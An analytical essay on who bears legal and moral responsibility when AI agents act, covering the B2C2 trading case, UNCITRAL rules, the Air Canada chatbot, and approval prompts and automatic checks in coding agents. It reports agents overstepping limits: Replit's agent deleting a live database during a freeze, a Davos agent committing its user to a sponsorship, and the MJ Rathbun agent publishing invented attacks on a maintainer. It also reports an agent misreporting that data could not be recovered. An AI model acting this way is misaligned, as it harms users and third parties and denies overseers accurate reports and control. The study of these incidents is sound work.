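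After training on years of trades, a learning agent might offer ether at absurd prices whenever an exchange ran short of orders, because such offers had occasionally made money. It would in effect have learned to profit from other people's system failures, though no programmer had intended this or written it into the code. On a strict reading of the Singapore test, a firm's windfalls would be safer the less it understood its agent. B2C2 would have won even more easily with a learning agent, because no programmer would have had any relevant knowledge.

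*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the Singapore rule, considers systems that can respond differently to the same input and that run without human involvement. The programmer test can still work when a program's output is random. Someone who writes a program to try random high prices, hoping to catch a careless buyer, has the guilty intention whichever price comes up. But the test fails when the program's strategy comes from training, because then there may be no intention to find.

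Part of the appeal court's version would still work, because it includes what the person running the program learns before the trade. If a firm's records show that its agent keeps profiting from other people's errors, and the firm leaves it running, the firm has the relevant knowledge. A court could also ask what the firm should have discovered by testing the agent, though under Singapore law it would also need to find unconscionable conduct. These questions are more useful against a trading firm that reviews its results every day than against a traveller who has never opened the agent's log.

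Agents built on language models often write out their reasoning. An agent might write in its log that a seller has probably left a zero off the price, then accept the offer. If a human employee had noticed this while negotiating, the law would normally treat the employer as knowing it too. It would be odd to let the owner keep the bargain only because a program noticed the error instead of an employee. But a court that used the log this way would be looking at the agent's reasoning rather than the programmer's state of mind.

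Mance's test is easier to adapt because it depends on what a reasonable trader would think of the result and does not require a programmer.

### Rules written for automated contracts

The Singapore judges had to adapt the general law of mistake, but some legislators had already written rules for contracts made by programs. Nearly every American state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which calls such programs "electronic agents". Section 14 confirms that they can form contracts. Under the Maine Legislature's version, *Automated transaction*, two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person who voluntarily does something, such as clicking a button, that they have reason to know will complete the deal.

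The drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for the results. In their official comments, they anticipated that artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that learn from experience and change their own instructions. They left the courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Section 10, on errors, mainly protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a customer who wants one printer types 11, and the shop's website accepts the order without giving the customer a chance to correct it. The customer can escape the deal by promptly reporting the error, taking reasonable steps to return the printers, and not using or benefiting from them. A shop can't remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a page where customers check their orders.

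The rule does not help someone whose own agent makes the mistake. If the Lisbon assistant bought 11 tickets instead of one, the program would have made the error, so the traveller would have to rely on the airline's terms or the ordinary law of mistake. In 1999 it was natural to assume that the shop would use software and the customer would type the order.

In July 2024, the United Nations' trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted newer rules, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, as a template that countries can enact. The rules cover systems whose output is not fully predictable. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

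Article 7 lets the parties agree how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, it attributes each action to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify this person, a court can consider factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user cannot avoid attribution just because the result was unexpected, but other law decides whether the person identified has to pay.

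Article 8 softens this rule. The other party cannot rely on an action if two things are true:

1. The person behind it could not reasonably have expected it.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Countries can leave this article out, because some people involved in drafting it thought existing law was enough and worried that a special rule would interfere with it. The article is easier to apply to learning agents than the Singapore test is, since it concerns the people making the deal rather than whoever wrote the program.

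Article 8 might not have settled the Singapore case, however. Pulsar and Tomita could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, and it is unclear under article 8 whether a firm "should have known" something that would have been obvious only to a person who was. The majority and Mance disagreed about much the same question. Article 8 also applies only if the parties haven't agreed otherwise, and under Quoine's terms, filled orders were irreversible.

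### Actual and apparent authority

UNCITRAL leaves the law of agency in place. That law determines when one person can make a contract on behalf of another, and it distinguishes actual from apparent authority.

Actual authority comes from what the owner tells the agent, including what the instruction reasonably implies. If a manager asks an assistant to organise lunch for 20 people, the assistant may order sandwiches without asking, but not hire a hotel for the weekend.

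An agent has apparent authority to bind its owner when the owner has led others to believe that the agent has been given that power. Suppose a firm's manager tells a caterer that an assistant handles all the firm's events, but privately tells the assistant to spend no more than £500. If the assistant orders £900 worth of food, the firm has to pay, because the caterer could not have known about the limit. The belief must come from something the owner said or did, so an assistant cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

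Agency law traditionally requires the agent to be a person, so a software agent does not strictly qualify. Judges can still borrow both ideas, since these depend mostly on what the owner did. Mance raised one of them when he wondered whether Quoine had "ostensible" (apparent) authority to bind Pulsar to sell bitcoin it didn't have. He did not pursue the question because the parties had not argued it.

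### A sponsorship agreed overnight

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case, reported by the *New York Times* in March 2026, in which an agent went well beyond its instructions. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When he said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

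That payment does not show whether he owed the 24,000 francs. The answer could vary by country, but the general principles of authority support a reasonable case for each side.

The businessman could argue that contract law goes by what people communicate, not what they privately intend. He had no way of seeing Heyneman's instructions. If the messages came in Heyneman's name from Heyneman's account, the businessman may have thought he was dealing with Heyneman himself. Heyneman chose to let a program negotiate overnight, and he could have denied it the power to agree to anything. Pattie Maes's marketplace agents of the 1990s already let a seller set a lowest price before haggling began.

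The businessman could even claim that the agent had actual authority. Sponsorship is a common way to get a place on a conference stage, so a request for a speaking slot might imply permission to pay for one.

Heyneman has a good answer to this last argument. He asked for a slot or some meetings and, on the reported facts, did not mention spending money. A sensible human assistant would have checked with him in the morning before committing him to $31,000. Apparent authority is also hard to find unless Heyneman did something to suggest that the agent could spend such sums. When someone lets an assistant send e-mails, the recipients can infer that it may arrange meetings, but not that it may buy whatever they offer.

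Heyneman's position is weaker if he argues that the deal was an obvious mistake. Under article 8, he would have to show that the businessman should have known Heyneman did not expect the deal. The price alone would not show that, because a five-figure sponsorship at Davos does not look like a malfunction the way ether at 250 times the market price does.

The outcome should therefore depend largely on whether the businessman could tell he was dealing with a program. If he believed he was writing to Heyneman, it would be harsh to make him bear the loss from a program he did not know about. If the agent had introduced itself as an AI assistant, he had good reason to ask Heyneman to confirm a commitment of this size, which would have taken one e-mail. An agent that discloses that it is an AI may protect its owner as well as the people it deals with.

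An owner can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If Heyneman had accepted the sponsor's benefits knowing what the agent had promised, he could hardly have refused to pay for them. He instead refused the sponsorship and then paid for his own access to the event, which looks more like a separate deal.

Yao is more concerned with the company behind the agent. He compares Heyneman to someone who hires an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and left the agent to choose the means. On this view, a general request for access to Davos should not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer may be liable if it let the agent agree to payments with no spending cap and no approval prompt. If Heyneman had knowingly let the agent make whatever contracts it chose, he would share the fault.

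The comparison comes from tort law, the law of wrongs such as negligence. Its tests for agents that depart from their instructions matter more when an agent injures a stranger. People can authorise an independent contractor to make deals for them, so the comparison does not show that the businessman had no contract. But it may show who should ultimately bear the cost. Heyneman could owe the businessman the fee and still have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law leaves room for such claims, although the supplier's terms of service might exclude or limit them. If the claim succeeded, the businessman would still have his deal and the supplier would have a reason to add a spending cap.

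### When the company's own system gets it wrong

Agents can also cost people money by giving them false information. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of his ticket's issue date. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at the ordinary fare, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

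In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot told customers because the chatbot was part of the company's website.

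The airline's better argument was that Moffatt could have followed the link and read the correct policy. The tribunal replied that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. This seems right, because Air Canada could test and correct its chatbot, while Moffatt had no way to know which answer to trust.

The tribunal based the award on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It did not need to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise. If it had needed to, apparent authority would have been much easier to find than in the Davos case, because Air Canada itself had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. The decision does not bind other courts, but article 10 of the Model Law is similar. Under that article, a party generally cannot escape the legal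 consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system.

In June 2026, a German court ruled against Google over the AI summaries it shows alongside ordinary search results. Such summaries can harm people who never used the system. Moffatt had chosen to ask the chatbot a question, but thousands of strangers might read a summary that falsely says a plumber has gone bankrupt before the plumber knows the summary exists.

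Google also has less reason to blame other websites for a summary than for a list of links. A link takes readers to what someone else wrote, but Google's system writes the summary and may combine two accurate pages into a false sentence. The plumber can only complain about a wrong summary, while Google can withdraw it and decide which searches produce summaries.

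## Coding agents and approval prompts, or how much control users exercise

Jake Moffatt could do little about Air Canada's chatbot except distrust it. People who use coding agents, which write and run software for them, have many more ways to control what happens. One is to give the agent a written order, but in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin found that this can be a very weak control.

Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes it. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's standing instructions also required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. During the freeze, the agent ran a command that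 wiped the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

### Orders that nothing enforced

The agent then wrote, falsely, that Lemkin could not get the data back by rolling the project back to an earlier state. He recovered the data, and in a post quoted in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the rollback had worked after all. The Stack pointed to Replit documentation that described database changes as part of a rollback. Lemkin could have undone the damage all along, but he nearly gave up because he relied on the agent to tell him whether he could. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

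When he asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had "panicked". That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its own mistake as easily as a plausible false answer about rollbacks.

Lemkin says he told the agent 11 times, in capital letters, not to make changes. But SaaStr says enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" on Replit at the time. SaaStr also asks whether it was partly at fault, since its team had never realized that the preview and development versions of the application shared one database.

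An instruction to a language model is part of the model's input text, and the model will usually follow it but is not guaranteed to. Permissions are stronger because other software blocks forbidden actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

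Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan changes but not make them. According to its current documentation, Replit also warns users about updates that could remove data and lets them test an update on a copy of the live database.

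Separate databases protect the live data whether or not the agent follows instructions. Only Replit could have built that separation into its platform, so the company seems to deserve more of the blame than Lemkin, who had forbidden the change in the only way he knew. However, he could have kept his own copy of the data.

### Six controls and the powers they give

| Control | How it works | Power it gives the user |
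|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The agent waits for permission before one action | Setting limits, one action at a time |
| Limited permissions | The agent can reach only certain files, accounts or functions | Setting limits in advance |
| Restricted environment | The agent works in a sealed-off area or on a copy | Setting limits, and undoing effects by discarding the copy |
| Plan review | The agent describes its whole approach before starting | Setting limits, and following the work more easily |
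| Automatic check | Other software examines each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous | Setting limits, although the developer chooses most of them |
| Backup | The system keeps earlier versions of the data | Undoing effects |

Users also need a stop button and a record of what the agent has done, because none of these six controls replaces them.

Limited permissions and restricted environments work even while the user is asleep, but someone has to set them up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that letting an agent act freely inside a restricted environment is safe only if someone has configured that environment correctly. Backups can restore lost data, but they cannot take back a confidential file that the agent has published.

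Approval prompts depend most on the user's attention, and they often give the user little to go on. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents and the files they work on, found that the user's review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

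A user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a setup script is approving whatever the script contains. Someone in Lemkin's position might well approve a short database command, but would be much less likely to do so if the prompt read "Permanently delete the records of 1,200 executives?"

### What users do as they gain experience

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In early 2026, it required users to approve each action by default, but they could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

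Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A newcomer who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, users can oversee an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

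Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions made in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average. A traveller who asks an agent for a cheap flight to Lisbon divides the work in much the same way. Users who have to approve all ten actions must review the details they wanted to leave to the agent.

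But the interruption figures are weaker evidence of watchfulness than they appear. The most common reason for interrupting, given in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users may interrupt more to get better code, or to get it sooner, rather than to guard against danger. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who go on to use an agent 750 times may have been more trusting than others from the start.

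Interrupting also works only if the user acts before the harm is done. By January 2026, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Even a user who is watching may be too slow, since a single command can do the damage, as it did when Lemkin's database disappeared.

Supervision by interruption is therefore a different kind of control, better for steering a long piece of work than for preventing a single irreversible action. An experienced user who lets an agent run freely on a copy of the data, with a backup, may have more control than a newcomer who approves each command on the live system, but has less without the copy and the backup. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its customers' own software were irreversible, a small share that still amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of nearly a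 million.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of the prompts concern harmless commands, so this rate does not prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to a prompt for a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on what.

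Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of these 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked only six that the check allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89% to just under 90%, and 110 would still have gone through.

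People became less vigilant as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers can leave it running, so the design deserves some scrutiny. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and people may read more carefully when they do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of those who answered questions about permissions, 76.6% said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

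Users' reports of their own care may not be reliable, though. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every prompt defeated the purpose of working faster, because there was something to click every ten seconds. Anthropic tested different people, but a catch rate of 13.6% would be surprising if nearly half of users really read prompts carefully.

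The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test were also obvious, which may have made them easier for the automatic check to catch. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up a project, for example, may or may not permit the agent to delete old versions of it. Sebastian Heyneman's request for a speaking slot at Davos similarly left unclear whether his agent could spend money. Anthropic wrote that the check was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes were high.

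People can do better than 13.6% under other conditions. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who approved or refused each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They had only 18 prompts to read, in plain language, and nothing else to do.

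However, the two percentages measure different things. Buying $12 of travel insurance without being asked is much less serious than running a destructive command, and some participants may have welcomed it. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Another group in Yan's experiment set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions for later, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompts appeared. They still felt as much in control as the other participants. Norman wanted people to have control as well as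 the feeling of it, but in this experiment the feeling did not indicate how many unrequested actions the assistant carried out.

### Better questions and a new default

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of these rejections must reflect a preference for another approach rather than a concern about danger. But plans also arrive less often than permission requests, describe the work in readable language, and concern decisions that people mostly keep for themselves. Users seem willing to exercise judgement when they are asked a question they can answer.

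Anthropic instead made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

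Osmani explains in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that OpenAI's Codex has a similar option, which gives final approval to a separate reviewing agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, criticises commercial agents for often leaving people to choose between endless prompts and an automatic reviewer over which they have little or no control. Anthropic lets organisations add their own prohibitions, which answers part of this criticism, but the developer still writes most of the rules.

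Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence for the change than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do so because their work is more dangerous.

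### Why people like to have the last word

An experiment that predates current agents suggests one reason developers relied on approval prompts for so long, even though the prompts catch so little. Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014), in *The Buck Stops There*, asked 94 graduate business students to imagine having an agent called TARA arrange their travel to job interviews. Some read that TARA would choose and book a trip without further approval. Others read that it would recommend a trip and a few alternatives, then wait for their decision. The students who kept the final approval were more willing to delegate.

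Students who felt more accountable for the bookings intended to delegate more, although the researchers had expected them to delegate less, as managers tend to do with human subordinates. Stout and colleagues suggest that students saw the agent as something to blame if the trip went wrong, but they did not test this explanation. They also measured what students intended to do with an imaginary agent, not what they did with a real one.

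However, the later evidence complicates the result about final approval. People hand over more work when there is an approval step because they expect it to give them control. If they stop reading the prompts after a few weeks, they have delegated more than they would have accepted without that step. The students' apparent hope of shifting blame may also be mistaken. Stout and colleagues warn that users could be surprised to be held accountable, especially when the agent had given them a chance to prevent the error.

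### Whether a habitual click can carry responsibility

A user who is asked to approve an action can stop it by declining, so they have control in an obvious sense. They usually don't know what the command will do, but ignorance is no excuse if it comes from carelessness. The law generally holds people to contracts they sign without reading, and one could argue that approvals should work the same way.

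Approving a prompt is only weakly comparable to signing a document. A signature binds the signer largely because the other party needs to rely on it, which doesn't show that the signer deserves blame. With an approval prompt, the party relying on the click is often the developer, which also decides how many prompts appear and how much they explain. A developer who knows that, after 50 prompts, people catch only about one dangerous command in 20 cannot reasonably treat the next click as a considered decision. Doing so would make the user a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they have little control over.

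*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* reports experimental evidence that people can escape blame by delegating a decision to an intermediary who has no real power over it. This suggests that asking users for approval could deflect blame in a similar way. A user who must approve dozens of unreadable commands in an afternoon has some power over what the agent does, but so little that the finding is worrying.

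But excusing every habitual click would let users avoid responsibility by never reading the prompts. In most cases, it is better to judge an earlier decision. We blame a driver who falls asleep at the wheel for setting out exhausted, even though nobody can control a car while asleep. Similarly, a software engineer who connects an agent to the only copy of a customer database had time to think about that choice and should have expected to tire of the prompts. A beginner who did not know that the agent could reach the live data is much less to blame.

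Users are sometimes fully responsible for what they approve. If an agent rarely asks for approval, and then asks in plain words whether to delete 1,200 records permanently, a user who approves without reading has little excuse. Maes's thresholds let users require more confidence for a deletion than for filing a message, and a developer can similarly reserve approval prompts for high-stakes actions.

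Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make clear whether the user can reverse an action, and that products avoid treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The second recommendation also matters for blame, because if an agent turns 50 approvals from a tired user into a standing permission, its developer has a record of consent that the user never really gave.

### Who answers when software does the checking

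When an automatic check replaces the approval prompt, the developer decides which actions to block and how much risk of error to accept. The developer can also measure and reduce the errors, while the user generally can't see why a particular command passed. If the check misses a dangerous command, the user had no warning to ignore. Responsibility for the miss therefore lies mainly with the developer, much as the designer of Matthias's cancer program was responsible for how it balanced missed cancers against false alarms.

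However, the developer may not be at fault for the miss. A check that stops 89% of dangerous commands may be the best anyone can currently build, and in Anthropic's test it did far better than the people it replaced. The developer would still be answerable in Kiener's sense, and a legal system could reasonably make the developer pay.

Like Mateescu's managers, the user keeps some responsibility. In *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, Spinellis expects anyone who delegates to set constraints, check progress and arrange for help if something goes wrong. The developer's check doesn't cover the choice of task or whether the agent should have the company's passwords.

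Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The advice is sensible, but it returns the most dangerous decisions to the reviewers who did so badly in the company's own test. It would be fairer to hold users to this advice if the product flagged those few decisions and explained them at the time. A sentence near the end of a long announcement is a much weaker basis for doing so, particularly for users who never chose the automatic mode and only kept the default.

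Tying liability too closely to who checks a command is also dangerous. Suppose courts made developers pay for every dangerous command their software missed, but never for one that a user had approved. A developer would then have a financial reason to prefer user approval prompts, which catch about one dangerous command in seven, to a software check that catches about eight in nine. Customers would suffer more accidents and receive less compensation for them.

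Courts could avoid this by comparing each safeguard with the available alternatives. A developer who keeps relying on prompts after learning how rarely they work may be more at fault than one who uses a better check that occasionally fails. The English statement addresses supervision, which leaves room for such a comparison. Under that approach, an approval prompt before the deletion would not by itself have excused Replit for keeping live data where a development agent could wipe it.

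## The agent that attacked a programmer's reputation

In February 2026, a stranger's agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh's character after he rejected its code. Unlike Jason Lemkin, who chose to use the agent that deleted his database, Shambaugh had not chosen to use this one.

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, free software for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh wrote *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts on the incident, when nobody knew whose agent it was.

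### A rejected contribution

The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to accounts and tools and lets it work on a schedule. It used an account on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes, to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib in response to a task labelled "good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had prepared the task to give new programmers practice, and says that describing it took him longer than doing it would have. The project also required a human who understood the change to be involved in any new code.

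The agent replied with a link to an article on its own blog (Willison, 2026). In the article, about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", the agent wrote that Shambaugh had felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom". The agent had searched his past work for signs of hypocrisy and the web for personal information, and it presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent later apologised but left the article online.

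About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked to its article rather than his. He thought he had been unusually well prepared, since he knew what OpenClaw was and had time to publish a reply quickly. Then the news site Ars Technica ran a story about the incident with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI system had made up. The site withdrew the story, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Nobody had yet taken responsibility for MJ Rathbun, but Shambaugh saw the Ars Technica case as an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to be angry with.

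### What the operator set up

The agent's operator, who both owned and deployed it, came forward anonymously several days later. Shambaugh's fourth post quotes the operator's account of a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes, answer comments and set its own reminders to do all this. The operator had also told it to blog frequently, so that the operator could read the blog instead of dealing with messages.

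The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data, but no similar safeguard protected the people it wrote about. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The Decoder reports that the operator denied commissioning the article or reading it before publication. After the agent passed on the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared, and the operator did not explain why.

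OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. This agent's file contained the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", and an instruction to support free speech. It also contained instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

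Much of this account depends on a statement from the anonymous operator. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the context suggests a missing "not". Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5%. His evidence that the agent acted without direction includes GitHub records of its activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The article appeared eight hours in. The records suggest that a program was at work, but they do not show whether the operator sent it a message during those eight hours.

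People are responsible for what they tell a program to publish, so an operator who ordered the attack would clearly be responsible for it. Responsibility is harder to assign if the operator did not order the attack, which is more likely.

### Employees, contractors and frolics

When a worker harms a stranger, courts in many countries first consider whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor. An employer controls how the work is done as well as what it should achieve, and is vicariously liable for the employee's wrongs. Someone who hires an independent contractor specifies only the result, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. For example, a bakery would pay for an accident caused by its own driver, but usually not for one caused by an outside courier.

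An employer can also avoid liability if the employee has strayed too far from the job. If a bakery driver goes two streets out of the way for a coffee and has an accident, the bakery is still liable, because the trip is only a detour. The bakery is not liable for an accident that happens when the driver takes the van to the seaside for the weekend, which is called a frolic.

Neither test applies directly to a program, which cannot be anybody's employee. Yao borrows them as analogies, as he did for the Davos agent, because they deal with cases where one party sets a goal, another chooses the steps, and something goes wrong. He starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to the other. Yao does not think software shares plans in this sense, but an agent can imitate a partner well enough for its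 user to stop checking. He wants courts to find the point at which the agent's steps departed from what the user had agreed to.

### Four questions for the log

Yao's main evidence is the interaction log, the timed record of instructions, messages and actions. He proposes that courts classify the harmful step itself by asking four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step, as means to an end?
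3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect a third party?

If the step was an unauthorised means to the user's own objective, Yao applies the control test. If the agent substituted a new objective, he treats the step as a frolic. A "yes" to the fourth question means that the agent should have stopped to ask, but it does not establish which of the two cases applies.

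For MJ Rathbun, the answer to the first question is yes, since the operator wanted it to improve scientific software and write about the work. The answer to the third is probably yes too, because the operator had told it to blog and to answer comments without asking, although attacking a volunteer arguably broke the rule about not being an asshole. The answer to the fourth is clearly yes, because the agent published claims about a named person and nobody reviewed them.

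The second question is harder. The agent may have been trying to shame Shambaugh into accepting its code, in which case the article was a bad way to pursue the operator's objective. Or it may have dropped that objective and been pursuing a quarrel. The agent's demand in the article that maintainers judge code on its merits fits the first reading, while the phrase "Fight back" fits the second. The operator's messages and the agent's intermediate steps might show which is right, but Shambaugh had only the public record.

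Yao thinks the agent drifted from the objective when it wrote the attack, but he treats its publication as a question of design, since the system allowed a legally risky step without confirmation. This division is a little artificial, because an unpublished draft would not have harmed Shambaugh. Publication is the step a court would need to classify.

A court would also have to decide whether the article was unlawful. Shambaugh calls it defamatory, but defamation generally requires a false statement of fact, and calling someone insecure is closer to an opinion. His case would be stronger if he relied on the invented details.

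### What a "Reasonable Agent" would do

Yao also proposes a four-part standard of care for developers, which he calls the "Reasonable Agent" standard. MJ Rathbun's system seems to have fallen short on most of the four parts.

An agent should describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it. In this case, it should have shown the operator the article and waited for approval. It should also reveal how certain it is and where its claims come from, which might have exposed the invented details. It should check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by verifying its sources before making factual claims about someone. Whoever controls the records should keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. If the log is missing or selective, Yao would let a court draw conclusions against that party.

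The operator, who ran the agent on their own virtual machine, probably controlled the records. A court could therefore hold gaps in the log against the operator, but only if Shambaugh could find out whom to sue.

The confirmation step is the most useful of the four, but it works only if the user reads the prompts. Someone who writes "you respond, dont ask me" might well approve an article unread or turn the prompts off. Yao accepts that users may approve everything out of habit. He would let a user bear more of the fault for making an informed choice to use autonomous mode, but he would not let a developer treat general permission to send replies as permission to invent damaging claims about people. That seems right, since the claims hurt someone other than the person who gave permission. A prompt reading "Publish an article accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice?" would also be much harder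 to approve without thinking than most prompts in Claude Code.

### The reward for looking away

On a simple reading, the control test puts careful owners at greater legal risk than careless ones. Suppose one owner reads every draft their agent writes and corrects most of the mistakes, but misses a false claim about a stranger. Another owner lets the agent decide what to publish. The first owner resembles an employer because they control how the agent works, while the second resembles someone who has hired a contractor.

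Treating the article as a frolic would not make the owner liable, because Yao says that the user's vicarious liability then disappears completely and the developer becomes strictly liable. Both approaches would shift responsibility from the owner to the developers of OpenClaw, which is free software, and to several model companies, each of which saw only part of what the agent did.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the same difficulty in American copyright law. In its hypothetical example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy huge amounts of protected material. The request was lawful and too general to show that the user knew about the copying. Vicarious liability also fails if the user had no practical ability to supervise the agents. California's AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy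 as a complete defence, but a test that favours distant owners would let them make much of the same argument again.

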